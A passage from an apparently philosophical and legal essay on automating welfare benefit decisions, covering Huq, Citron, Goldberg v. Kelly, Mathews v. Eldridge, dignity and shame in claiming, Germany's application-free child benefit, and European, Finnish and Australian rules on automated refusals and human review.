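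Huq replies that reviewers also introduce mistakes. In 2005 the Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. Other studies found that when probation officers overrode risk assessments, they made them less accurate. He also expects wealth, knowledge and social class to determine who appeals. In his example, an undeserving Elizabeth Taylor appeals alongside the deserving Catherine, and the reviewer cannot easily tell which of them is honest.

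These studies are about predicting crime, where nobody can look up the right answer when making the decision. Catherine Taylor's problem involved a fact that someone could check. Similarly, a claimant who disputes a wage record can produce a payslip, which gives the reviewer better evidence than the program had. An official who overrides a risk score may have only a hunch about the same evidence. Huq's studies are therefore a good reason to distrust overrides of predictions, but a weaker reason to distrust corrections of fact.

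He also argues that when the law lists in advance the only facts that count, a claimant may have nothing relevant to add. This is true of someone who asks for an exception to a savings limit. But the agency's record of the listed facts may still be wrong.

Huq's last reply is that correcting cases one at a time can delay repairs to the system that produced the errors. He says the main question is whether a flawed system classified Taylor, not whether it made an error in her case. Criminal courts, after all, accept that some convictions will be wrong. This argument is hard to accept when the law entitles Taylor to the benefit. Even if a state knows in advance that any procedure will sometimes fail, it can still have a duty to correct a mistake when someone points it out. Agencies also discover faults in their systems through complaints, as Huq concedes when he says individual reviews might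 help diagnose wider problems.

Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from the flaws of human decision-makers. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, so comparing error rates leaves out part of what matters. Huq could agree about some decisions, because he also sets limits on what machines should decide.

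### A well-calibrated machine

Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. Under this right, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. This is broader than the statistical meaning of "well calibrated", which is that, for example, about 30 per cent of people who score 30 per cent have the predicted outcome. Huq adds that lawyers still need to work out when an algorithm satisfies the requirements of due process, privacy and equality.

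For a jobseeker in a risk band, this might mean being able to make the agency show how it tested the tool and whether it misclassifies people like her more often than others. That would be valuable but would do little for someone whose own record is wrong in an otherwise excellent system.

Huq would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical or other normative element, and out of areas with too little data. An official would presumably still decide whether someone had good reason to leave her job. But his reason is that machines cannot do these tasks well, and he wrote in 2020 that he did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada for generative AI to read the transcripts and evidence from unemployment benefit hearings and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify each claim. A human referee would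 check each recommendation, and the state hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The plan concerns the kind of contested case that Huq expected people to keep deciding, though it does not show that the software judges well.

### Citron's repairs

Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) is mainly about software that applies rules, which is closer to ordinary benefits administration than the machine learning that interests Huq. Her main example is CBMS, Colorado's public benefits system, whose programmers altered more than 900 rules when translating them into code. One error subjected breast cancer patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to income and asset limits that the law did not set for them.

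Citron illustrates the problem with a sixty-year-old woman on food stamps who lost her apartment, spent two weeks at her sister's home and now lives on the street. Federal law can treat people as homeless while they stay with someone else, if the stay is no more than 90 days. A caseworker enters the woman's details and has to say whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy required. The system classifies her as not homeless, and the worker adopts the result. The worker may have misunderstood her, or the code may contain the wrong rule, but the woman has no way to find out, even though she dealt with a person throughout.

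An appeal may not help if the notice fails to explain the decision. Citron reports that systems in California and Texas ended people's benefits with no prior notice. She also worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence points against it. A hearing officer who is impartial between two witnesses may still assume the computer is right.

Citron proposes remedies for each of these problems. Systems should keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind every step, so that the agency can tell the woman which rule excluded her. Agencies should train hearing officers to expect errors from computers, and require them to explain in detail any reliance on a computer's decision. Agencies should also test the software before launch and after every policy change, using difficult hypothetical cases written by independent experts. Citron would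 also publish the source code and give the public, including benefit recipients, a say in the design.

She would leave the decision to an official where the law lets people plead extenuating circumstances that nobody can list beforehand. Otherwise, her proposals allow a program to decide first as long as the claimant can find out why and challenge the result. An audit trail is much more useful when the program applies rules than when it relies on statistics, because the woman can dispute a reason like "You stayed with your sister" but not a list of several hundred numerical weights.

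### A hearing before the money stops

American law on benefit hearings largely comes from the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. One of them, Juan DeJesus, had lost his because he refused counselling for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed a complaint, without settling whether he used drugs.

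Several officials took part in the city's procedure. A caseworker had to discuss any doubts with the recipient, a supervisor had to agree that payments should stop, and a more senior official would review the file if the recipient objected in writing. But the recipient could not speak to the official who made the final decision, and the Court ruled that this omission made the procedure inadequate. It held that before payments stop, a recipient must receive notice of the reasons and have a chance to present her case in person and question the witnesses against her. The decision-maker must be impartial, must have had no part in the original decision, and should give reasons for the decision.

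The majority argued that someone who wrongly loses welfare may have nothing to live on while she waits for an appeal. Many recipients could not write well enough to defend themselves on paper, and a written statement is a poor basis for judging whether someone is telling the truth. A person who speaks directly to the decision-maker can also adapt her argument to whatever seems to worry him.

All of these reasons treat the hearing as a means to a correct decision. The Court said that a hearing before termination has "one function only", to protect recipients from losing benefits by mistake. The opinion mentions the nation's commitment to "the dignity and well-being of all persons" as a reason for having welfare at all. Hearings serve that dignity indirectly, by keeping payments going to people who qualify. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a recipient needs to speak in person when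 nobody disputes the facts. *Goldberg* therefore offers little support to a woman who admits that her savings are over the limit and wants a hearing anyway.

Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people, even those it owed nothing, until it held a hearing. The Court gave more weight to such costs six years later.

### Weighing the cost of another safeguard

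George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. According to FindLaw's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a state agency sent him a questionnaire in 1972, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it thought his disability had ended. Eldridge wrote back to disagree. The agency stopped his benefits, and he sued because it had not given him a hearing first.

In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to two. As Citron summarises the test, courts weigh three things:

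1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how far an extra safeguard would probably reduce the risk of a mistake;
3. the government's interests, including the cost of the safeguard.

The Court thought a disabled worker was less likely to be destitute than a welfare recipient, partly because he could claim welfare if he became poor enough. It also thought that doctors could explain a medical condition in writing better than most welfare recipients could explain their circumstances. Eldridge could see his file and reply to it, and he would receive back payments if he won.

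To apply the test, suppose the woman from the warehouse is now receiving income support, and a program stops it because her former employer reported her last wage a month late. *Goldberg* would entitle her to a hearing before the cut if she asked for one, but many people do not ask. Should an official also have to telephone every claimant before a cut takes effect?

Citron cites the judge Richard Posner's reading of the test, on which courts should minimise the combined cost of mistakes and procedures. An extra safeguard is then worth having if

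(e₀ − e₁) × L > C

where e₀ is the share of cuts that are wrong without the safeguard, e₁ is the share with it, L is the harm from one wrongful cut, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case. Suppose that 8 per cent of the program's cuts are wrong and that calls would reduce this to 2 per cent. If a wrongful cut does $1,500 of harm, each call prevents an average of $90 of harm. If a call costs $40, including the benefits the agency pays while it waits, the agency should make the calls.

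Now suppose the woman wants an expert to examine the code, at a cost of $200,000. Even perfect accuracy would be worth only $120 in her case, so a court that looked at her case alone would refuse. Citron wants courts to count instead the benefit to everyone whose case the software will decide. If the program makes 10,000 cuts a year and the expert finds a fault that causes half the errors, correcting it prevents $600,000 of harm every year. A programmer has to correct the code only once, whereas every hearing costs money.

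Her correction is convincing, but the result still depends on L, and it is hard to put a price on a month without rent money for someone who has no savings. Some people are also troubled that, under the formula, claimants have less ground to demand that anyone listen to them as the program becomes more accurate. If better software reduces wrongful cuts to one in a thousand, and calls would still prevent three-quarters of them, then each call prevents only about a dollar of harm, and the formula implies that the agency should stop calling.

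### What accuracy leaves out

In the year of the *Eldridge* decision, the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained that the Court "views the sole purpose of procedural protections as enhancing accuracy" (quoted in Huq). He thought that procedures also matter for people's dignity. In a 1981 article he wrote that we need to explain and justify our actions, and that losing the chance to do so "denies our self-worth". In a later book, which Citron quotes, he added that Kafkaesque procedures stop people from planning rationally and making informed choices.

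The point about planning is the easier one for defenders of automation to accept. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh develops a similar idea, informed self-advocacy. She argues that people subject to powerful institutions need to understand how those institutions make decisions, so that they can pursue their own interests and hold decision-makers to account. A letter stating that her savings are $200 over the limit lets the woman work out when she might qualify and what to dispute if the figure is wrong, whereas a letter giving only a risk score of 0.71 does not.

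A claimant needs an explanation of a refusal even if the refusal is correct. The state can therefore wrong her without making an error, by leaving her unable to understand her position. But meeting this need doesn't require a human decision-maker, because a program that applies a fixed rule can give her a complete explanation, perhaps a better one than a busy clerk would.

Mashaw's point about self-worth is harder to separate from the presence of a person. Suppose the woman wants to explain that the extra $200 is for her mother's funeral. The law makes no exception for funerals, so her explanation couldn't change the result. If the state should hear her anyway, the reason cannot be accuracy. The obvious alternative is that somebody should listen to her, and a program that stores her message and returns a polite reply may not have listened in the relevant sense. Accepting this seems to concede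 that the absence of a person can be wrong in itself.

Huq avoids the concession by denying that participation has this kind of value, at least as the basis of a right. He notes that legislatures often change people's benefits without hearing from each of them. He also suggests that our children may find dealing with machines "merely sensible and mundane" in situations that now seem dehumanising. But he admits in a footnote that he may have no complete response to the legal scholar T.R.S. Allan, who connects participation with a citizen's moral responsibility as an equal and with the law's claim to her allegiance. Allan's argument gives the state a reason to treat the woman as someone whose objections deserve an answer, if it wants her to accept its refusal as legitimate and not merely put up with it.

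### Whether participation needs a listener

Defenders of automation can give a better reply, that participation can matter for its own sake without a human audience. If a candidate is winning by a million votes, one more ballot will not change the result, but officials would seriously insult the voter by throwing it away. Nobody is insulted when a machine counts it. A hearing could be similar. The state would have to record the woman's objection, respond to what she said and be bound by its response, and a program might be able to do all of this on the state's behalf.

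Those who want a human to decide can answer that an explanation must be understood, not just counted like a ballot. The comparison with voting works well for a claimant correcting a wage figure, but less well for one explaining why she could no longer bear to work for a supervisor who bullied her. She wants the decision-maker to grasp what happened, and recording her words accurately is only part of that. Much of the dispute about automated appeals is over whether software could ever give her a fair hearing.

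The idea of a hearing that cannot change the result is also ambiguous. Usually, nobody knows beforehand what a claimant will say, so even a hearing that turns out to make no difference might have revealed a mistake. A concern for accuracy is therefore enough to explain why she should have had it. Accuracy stops being a reason only when everyone already knows that nothing she could say would matter, and then a hearing may not show her much respect. An official who listens to the story about the funeral but has no power to act on it might be kind, but the woman could reasonably feel that he had wasted her time. Defenders of automation can say that the state owes her an honest explanation and perhaps a better law.

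Defenders of this view can accept that a recipient should have a human listener without conceding all that Susienka wants. They can still let a program propose refusing or cutting her benefits, provided that any existing payments continue while she decides whether to object and that a person hears her if she asks for one. This is close to the arrangement in *Goldberg*, with a program in place of the caseworker.

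Supporters of this arrangement think that the state gives a claimant what it owes her by offering a hearing, even if she never objects. Susienka would say that the state owed her attention whether or not she asked. Huq's own observation about appeals makes the supporters' view harder to defend, since the people who do not ask may be those with the least money, knowledge or confidence. If so, an offer in a letter is not enough, and the agency should make it much easier to object. It could, for example, telephone people before cutting their benefits, or let them object by replying "no" to a text message.

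## The view that removing staff can treat recipients with more respect

Some claimants would rather not get that telephone call. For them, the worst part of claiming is dealing with an official, who may be rude or suspicious and asks about things they would not tell a neighbour. People who take the third position think the state can treat such claimants with more respect by leaving the official out.

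Supporters of this view can agree with Susienka that only a person can give recognition and still favor removing staff, because a person can also show contempt. Suppose the woman from the warehouse has a one in ten chance of a caseworker who grasps what a refusal would mean to her, and a three in ten chance of one who treats her as a scrounger. With a program, she would avoid the contempt but lose the chance of being understood. She could reasonably choose the program, and Susienka herself would let people who have experienced biased treatment make that choice.

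### Having to prove your own failure

Jonathan Wolff's *Fairness, Respect, and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998) gives a well-known account of how claiming welfare can be demeaning. It criticises luck egalitarianism, the theory that the state should compensate people for disadvantages they are not responsible for, but not for the results of their own choices. To apply this theory, the state has to find out why each person is badly off. Wolff imagined someone who cannot find work when jobs are plentiful. To qualify for support, he has to show that he tried and that his talents were not good enough. He must admit this to himself and then convince others. Wolff called this a "shameful revelation", and thought it would be shameful even in a society that sincerely believed in equality.

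According to Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, he also complained that constant demands to justify a claim can make people feel that nobody trusts them, and that staff in real benefit systems often treat recipients very rudely.

Software could reduce staff rudeness. It would also spare a claimant from telling a stranger face to face that no employer wants him. But he would still have to admit it to himself, and typing it into an online form may not feel much better. Wolff's remedy was to pay benefits unconditionally. Firth reports that in a later paper Wolff also considered whether sensitive interviews combined with counselling could test people without shaming them. Those interviews would take more staff time than an ordinary claim.

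Firth thinks Wolff was wrong about the ideal society. She argues that people feel shame when they believe they lack a quality they need in order to have value. In a society of convinced egalitarians, nobody would think that a person's value depends on marketable talents, so the man could reveal his lack of them without shame. She limits this defence to ideal societies, and in actual ones many people measure themselves by their jobs. Her analysis is still useful here because it traces shame to people's beliefs, and removing an official who may look down on the claimant does not change what the claimant thinks of himself.

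In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) makes a related criticism. She imagines a "State Equality Board" that sends compensation cheques with letters explaining why each person qualifies. The letter to people without valuable skills reads, "Your talents are too meager to command much market value." Other letters go to disabled people, whose lives the board considers less worth living, and to people it considers ugly. Anderson says that a state which requires evidence of personal inferiority reduces its citizens to "groveling for support".

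Anderson argues that the board could not solve the problem by keeping its reasons secret, because the payments would still express pity. She distinguishes pity from compassion, which responds to someone's suffering without comparing her to anyone. Pitying someone involves thinking that she is worse off than you and, when the pity concerns qualities people take pride in, that she is inferior to you. A program that silently classified a man as untalented and paid him would therefore still act on an insulting principle. Anderson would change the principle, so that people claim support as equal citizens who need it to live freely.

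She criticizes a philosophical theory, and many real tests are less insulting than her letters. A savings limit, for example, implies nothing about anyone's talents. Her criticism applies more strongly to tests of whether someone is too ill or unskilled to work, whether staff or software carries them out.

### What the job does to staff

The case against officials is stronger when it rests on what happens in benefit offices. In *The Decent Society* (1996), the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit defines a decent society as one whose institutions do not humiliate people. By humiliation he means behaviour or conditions that give someone a sound reason to consider her self-respect injured. Whether she feels humiliated does not settle whether she has been, and nobody has to intend it. An office can humiliate people by making them discuss their debts within earshot of a queue, even if every clerk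 is polite.

A program can spare her that queue. But people design programs, and Margalit's definition covers the conditions that people create. A website that logs a claimant out whenever she pauses to find a document could humiliate her too.

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka spent eight months working as a receptionist at an anti-poverty agency in the United States. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he writes that front-line staff must be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful all at once, usually without enough time or money. Many cope by narrowing their view of the job. Some become indifferent and just process people. Others come to see themselves as enforcers and look for cheats. A third group become caregivers who give so much to some clients that they neglect others.

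On this account, the job can make decent recruits callous, so better recruitment would not be enough to prevent disrespect. This strengthens the case for automation, though Zacka does not draw that conclusion. He thinks officials need discretion, and that colleagues with different attitudes can keep one another from going too far in any direction. But this would not protect a claimant who meets the enforcer when no colleague is there to restrain him.

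Experiments also show that some officials treat people differently because of who they seem to be. Hemker and Rink wrote to all of Germany's welfare offices for *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination* (2017), posing as people who were thinking of applying. They randomly varied five traits, including whether the person appeared to be German. The offices were about equally likely to reply to everyone, but they gave apparent foreigners significantly worse answers, which might put them off applying.

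In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Schram, Soss and colleagues gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions of invented clients and asked whether they would cut the clients' benefits for breaking a rule. A discrediting detail about the client made the case managers more likely to punish Black and Latina clients but not white ones. But staff might take more care when a real family would lose money. The German study avoids that problem because the officials thought they were answering real people.

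A program that applies a written rule and never receives the claimant's name cannot discriminate in this way. But the German officials discriminated when they gave advice, and automating decisions would not help if the same people went on answering questions. Some automated systems, such as the Flemish profiling tool, are also biased. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, a risk model counted foreign nationality against parents.

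Pamela McCorduck preferred an impartial computer because of this kind of human prejudice. She was speaking for women and minorities, who had less reason than Weizenbaum to expect fair treatment from a human judge. In *Panic and Privilege*, McCorduck (2020) goes further and blames much of the alarm about AI on privileged white men who have always been the cleverest people around and now feel threatened. She offers little evidence for this, and their alarm could be justified even if she is right about its cause.

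Her suspicion is still worth taking seriously in a dispute about recognition. People whom officials have always treated courteously lose more when those officials are removed than people who have always been made to wait. Philosophers and law professors are mostly in the first group. In the same piece, McCorduck mentions the objection that robot carers would only simulate caring about elderly people, and points out that humans sometimes do the same. But she does not assume that computers are already fair, and she lists accountability and transparency among the problems researchers still have to solve. A computer can also be impartial and harsh, if it applies a cruel rule to everyone.

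### Benefits that nobody has to claim

Some governments have removed the application as well as the official. Austria has paid its family allowance without one since 2015. When a baby is born, the civil registry passes the details to the tax office, which checks its records and pays the parents if nothing is missing.

Germany is about to do something similar with child benefit, which nearly all families receive whatever their income. Parliament passed the law (Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes*, 2026) on 9 July, and the upper house approved it on 25 September. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Hesse (2026) in *Bundesrat beschließt antragsloses Kindergeld ab 2027*. It will first cover families who already receive the benefit for an older child, and then firstborn children.

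The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines antragslosen Kindergeldes* (2026), sets out the procedure. The federal tax office gives each newborn a tax number and notifies the family benefits office. A program then checks whether that office knows every relevant fact, has no doubts about the claim and has details of a bank account to pay into. If so, it pays the benefit; otherwise the parents get a letter with a partly completed application. The government expects this to eliminate 40 per cent of applications, or about 300,000 a year. Each application takes roughly 40 minutes, so parents would save about 205,000 hours a year.

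Parents also lose a small choice. They now decide on the form which of them receives the money, but under the new procedure the office chooses. It can pick the parent whose account it already knows and, if in doubt, the mother, since parents have named her in nearly 75 per cent of past cases. Parents can change the recipient without giving a reason, but only for future payments. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Finanzausschusses* (2026) records that the governing parties told the office to avoid choices that would harm women in crisis and to check registration data for signs of separation. A mother who has just left her partner might prefer the form if the office would otherwise pay him.

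The new procedure gives families no right to be paid without applying. The office need not explain why it sent someone a form, and they cannot appeal against getting one. This seems a minor wrong, because they can still apply in the usual way. Mistaken payments are more troubling, because the office will demand the money back even from people who never asked for it. If the mistake was obvious, keeping quiet could in the worst case count as tax evasion from the second month, so recipients have to read the notice very carefully even though they no longer have to read a form.

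The procedure also does not reach everyone. Adoptive families and people arriving from abroad still have to apply. At first, parents also have to apply if neither works in Germany, because another EU country might then be legally responsible for paying them. As a result, two unemployed parents may have to fill in a form while their working neighbours receive the money automatically.

### Is it the official or the demand for proof?

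Child benefit is a poor test of whether automation spares people shame, because claiming it carried little shame before automation. An application shows only that somebody has had a baby. Benefits for people who are poor or unable to work are harder cases, because the state usually needs to know something that claimants would rather keep private.

In two hypothetical cases, whether recipients must prove their need matters much more than whether an official is involved. A clerk could send money to the parents of every newborn on a list without asking them anything. No parent would feel humiliated, even though an official handled every case. A website could require a man with depression to explain in 500 characters why he cannot get out of bed. He would never meet an official, but he would still have to make the shameful revelation that Wolff describes.

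The German figures fit this explanation. According to the bill, parents save the 205,000 hours because they no longer have to apply, while the government's administrative costs rise by about €147,000 a year. Clerks working from the same records could save parents just as much time, although they would be slower and cost more.

Research on take-up, the share of entitled people who receive a benefit, also suggests that forms matter a great deal. In *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits* (2015), Bhargava and Manoli describe an experiment with the United States tax authority. They wrote to 35,050 people who had not claimed a total of $26 million in tax credits for low earners, even after a first reminder. Simpler letters and a clearer statement of the amount led many more people to claim, but wording meant to reduce stigma did not have this effect.

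The experiment is only weak evidence that stigma is unimportant. A sentence in a letter may be too little to overcome years of embarrassment. People also claim this credit through the tax system, without facing a welfare caseworker, so the experiment did little to test those most ashamed of visiting an office. It does show that a government can reach more people by making the paperwork easier, with or without changes to its staff.

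Another American experiment found that help from a person can increase enrolment. In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Finkelstein and Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them. Over nine months, 6 per cent of those who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11 per cent of those who received information about the programme and 18 per cent of those who were also offered help with the application.

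The people who gave that help had no power to refuse anyone, which may explain why the experiment does not contradict the complaint about caseworkers. A claimant can admit to a helper that she does not understand a question without worrying that he will hold it against her. An agency could therefore automate the decision but keep staff to help people with their claims, since dismissing everyone would remove the helpers along with the enforcers.

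Some of the gain, however, comes from having no official. Simpler rules would not stop a prejudiced clerk from giving a worse answer to someone with a Turkish name. In a small town, the clerk may also be the claimant's neighbour, and the claimant may not want a neighbour to know about her debts, even if the form is short. Automation can also help simplify claims, because computers make it easy to collect facts from other agencies, and a state that already has the facts can stop asking people for proof. Whether that is more respectful depends on what the state does with the information.

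### Eubanks's objection

The American political scientist Virginia Eubanks thinks automation usually makes things worse. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), she argues that automated welfare systems continue a long history of controlling poor people. In *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare*, Currie and Stewart quote her view that the real goal has always been "to profile, police, and punish the poor".

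One of Eubanks's cases is Indiana, which replaced caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres. A commentary on her book from the RSA, a British social-reform charity, reports that refusals rose by 54 per cent in three years. A woman with cancer lost her medical support and her welfare payments, and the state accepted her appeal the day after she died. The commentary also explains Eubanks's idea of "ethical distance", which is that automation hides suffering from middle-class people, who can then accept unjust decisions without feeling guilty. On this view, the claimant may be glad not to meet an official, but society loses someone who would have seen how she lives.

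This is a serious objection to counting only the claimant's feelings. If embarrassment keeps poor people out of sight, a system that spares them embarrassment may also make it easier for everyone else not to notice them. But most middle-class voters never saw the inside of a welfare office anyway. Caseworkers did, and Zacka found that seeing need every day can make them indifferent to it. Officials reduce ethical distance only if they tell others what they have seen and somebody listens. An agency could also reduce this distance by publishing how many people it refuses and what happens to them.

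The Indiana figures do not isolate the effect of removing caseworkers, because the state also tightened its conditions and strengthened its sanctions, according to the RSA. Eubanks believes many of the worst features were deliberate. Politicians who want to refuse more claims can give human officials the same instructions. One commenter on the piece added that prejudice in people is hard to identify while bias in data can become visible over time, though this is true only if the agency lets someone check for it.

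Eubanks's other complaint is about surveillance. Well and colleagues examined it in Germany, where job centres use a system called ALLEGRO to administer unemployment benefit. They found that the system left officials broad discretion and did not score people's risk from past cases, but it increased surveillance by sharing claimants' data with other agencies. Keeping officials did not prevent this, which suggests that surveillance is a separate problem from the absence of staff, at least in this system.

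Benefits without applications make it harder to separate the two, since the state can avoid asking questions only by looking up the answers. Germany's pension records service could previously share data to check child benefit claims only when the claimant was a foreigner. The new law extends this to Germans. The benefits office can look up where parents work, and it can get their bank details from the agencies that pay jobseekers, because few people had registered an account for the purpose. A separate regulation, the Bundesrat's *Verordnung über den automatisierten Abruf von Daten der Träger der Leistungen* (2026), allows the office to retrieve jobseekers' benefit data automatically when it checks a claim.

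Defenders can reply that a payroll check is less intrusive than an interview about who sleeps in the spare room, and that the German checks apply to almost all parents. Well and colleagues note that welfare systems often subject people who need help to scrutiny that other people escape. Checking everyone is less likely to mark anyone out as a suspect, and extending the pension check to Germans removes one such distinction.

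But a woman who answers an official's questions at least knows what she has told him, and she can decide that the benefit is not worth answering them for. With automatic checks, she may not know what the state has found or who else will see it. In 2014, according to the RSA commentary, the governor of Maine used tracking data from benefit cards to accuse poor families of spending public money on alcohol, lottery tickets and cigarettes, and then released the data to the public. The families had not told a caseworker about their shopping, but his release of the data exposed it to far more people than a caseworker could have told.

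A state could reduce this risk by using shared data only to find and pay people who qualify. The German government, however, also intends the wider access to pension records to help prevent wrongful payments, including during regular checks on families who already receive the benefit.

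## The view that machines may grant but people must refuse

Germany's new child benefit procedure can pay a family without an official's involvement, but it cannot refuse a family. If it does not pay, it can only send the parents a form. People who take the fourth position would extend this arrangement to other benefits, so that a program could grant a benefit but only a person could refuse it.

This compromise appeals to people who disagree about what is wrong with full automation. Those who think the state owes claimants recognition can accept automated grants, since few people feel overlooked when they get what they asked for. Those who worry only about errors can also accept the compromise, because the errors that hurt claimants most are usually wrongful refusals.

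### Two dividing lines

Supporters often combine this idea with another, that machines may apply rules but only people may make judgements. Four possible decisions about the woman from the warehouse show that the two ideas sometimes lead to different conclusions.

| Decision | If only refusals need a person | If only judgements need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Pay her because her savings are under the limit | Program | Program |
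| Refuse her because her savings are over the limit | Person | Program |
| Pay her because she had good reason to leave her job | Program | Person |
| Refuse her because she had no good reason to leave | Person | Person |

Brennan and colleagues draw both distinctions. They want genuine human oversight whenever a decision could harm someone, and they think programs should not generally exercise discretion or make evaluative judgements. But they would let a program exercise discretion for a person's "clear and unambiguous benefit", which allows the third decision if her case is obvious enough.

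### Why a refusal might need a person

Refusals call for justification in a way that grants do not, and mistaken refusals also tend to do more harm than mistaken grants. If an agency wrongly pays someone $200, taxpayers share the loss and the agency may get the money back, but a person wrongly denied $200 bears the whole loss and may have nothing else to live on.

Requiring that a person make each refusal also changes an agency's incentives. Once a ministry has built a program that refuses claims, each further refusal costs it almost nothing and saves a payment. If an official has to spend ten minutes on each one, a government that wants to refuse more people has to hire more staff, and some of them may notice that something is going wrong. Most people still get a quick answer. If a program can approve four claims in five, officials only have to decide the rest.

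A refusal is hard to define, though. If the woman asks for $400 towards her rent and the program awards $250, it has granted part of her claim and refused the rest. Often the agency works out the amount and she never asks for a specific sum, so she may not notice that $150 is missing.

Brennan and colleagues cite an audit of the system that calculates Australia's age pensions, which estimated that between July 2021 and June 2024 the system underpaid people by A$1.33 billion and overpaid them by A$3.67 billion. The underpaid people were all receiving a pension, so an official who checked only refusals would not have seen their cases. If supporters of the compromise counted every payment below the full rate as a partial refusal, officials would have to check a large share of all claims, because means-tested benefits shrink as earnings rise. The compromise would then lose much of its speed.

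### Why a judgement might need a person

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends human judgment by appealing to individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. Statistical systems generalise, and fixed rules don't cover what the people who wrote them did not foresee, but a person can notice when something nobody listed matters in a particular case.

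Taken literally, individual justice is too demanding for people as well. Officials who believe the woman's story about a bullying supervisor probably do so partly because they have heard similar stories before. A more reasonable standard is that decision-makers be open to facts that nobody anticipated. Officials can meet this standard, though they do not always, and software might eventually meet it too. As Binns recognises, individual justice can also be inconsistent, because two officials who each consider a case on its merits may reach different decisions about similar people.

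Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan, in *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2023), point out that a rule can work well on average and still fail for particular people. They argue that a decision-maker must take seriously the possibility that the person in front of it is an exception, and must look harder when the decision could do more harm. Whether it has done enough depends on how far it has considered the individual, how much uncertainty remains and how serious the harm would be. A one-in-ten chance of error might be acceptable when an agency offers someone a training course, but not when it stops her income.

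This gives the two lines a common basis. Refusals deserve more care because they tend to do more harm, and judgements because they leave more doubt about the individual. But it also implies that both lines are rough, since some refusals do little harm and some simple rules leave a lot of doubt. The right is also not strictly a right to have a person decide, because a program that gathered better evidence before deciding might satisfy it.

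### How European laws draw the lines

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. It covers grants as well as refusals, because both have legal effects. The 1995 directive it replaced came closer to the compromise, because it allowed automated decisions about contracts when people got the contract they had asked for. The EU's separate directive on data protection in policing still refers to "adverse" legal effects.

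Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Welfare agencies mostly rely on the third. The article spells out rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision, but only for decisions based on a contract or consent. The legislature chooses the safeguards for decisions authorised by law. Someone refused a loan may therefore have a clearer right to human intervention than someone refused income support.

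The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. People must be able to oversee such a system and override its output, and agencies must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But people can oversee a system without reviewing each case, so the Act doesn't prohibit full automation. It does treat bad outcomes differently in one respect, since people can demand an explanation of the AI's role in a decision they believe has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

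The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so a lot of ordinary benefits software probably falls outside it. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them until December 2027.

Britain inherited Article 22 and then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organisation may now make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records used in disability benefit claims. The new law is much closer to the views of Huq and Citron than to a rule that only people may refuse claims, because a person becomes involved only after the refusal, if the claimant asks.

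Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows an authority to fully automate a decision only if legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. German social law is more permissive, and allows a benefits agency to automate a decision whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. But the agency must take account of any important facts the claimant reports that the automated procedure would miss. It could do this by adding a comment box to the form and sending every claim with a comment to an official, which would in effect let claimants say that they might be exceptions.

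Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, use both lines. An authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual consideration, or if an official has already dealt with the part that does. The program must follow rules that people wrote in advance, which excludes systems that learn from data. The person affected must also be able to request a free review, which the authority may not automate. The authority need not offer this review if it grants the request and the decision concerns nobody else. The limit for third parties is sensible, because granting one person's claim can mean refusing another's, as when separated parents both claim a benefit for the same child.

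### The Australian test

Australia's new National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) law goes further than these rules in one respect, because it expressly lets computer programs make decisions that involve judgement. According to *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide from the disability advocacy organisation PWDA, the law received royal assent on 20 August 2026 and its automation provisions took effect a week later.

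The agency's chief executive may now arrange for a program to take "administrative action", which includes making or refusing to make a decision. The program can act under listed provisions about paying claims and grouping the supports in older plans. The minister can add other provisions, though parliament can veto the additions. The law doesn't require a person to make the refusals. According to the Parliament of Australia memorandum, programs are expected to reject claims that, for example, arrive too late or would exceed the funding limit in the person's plan.

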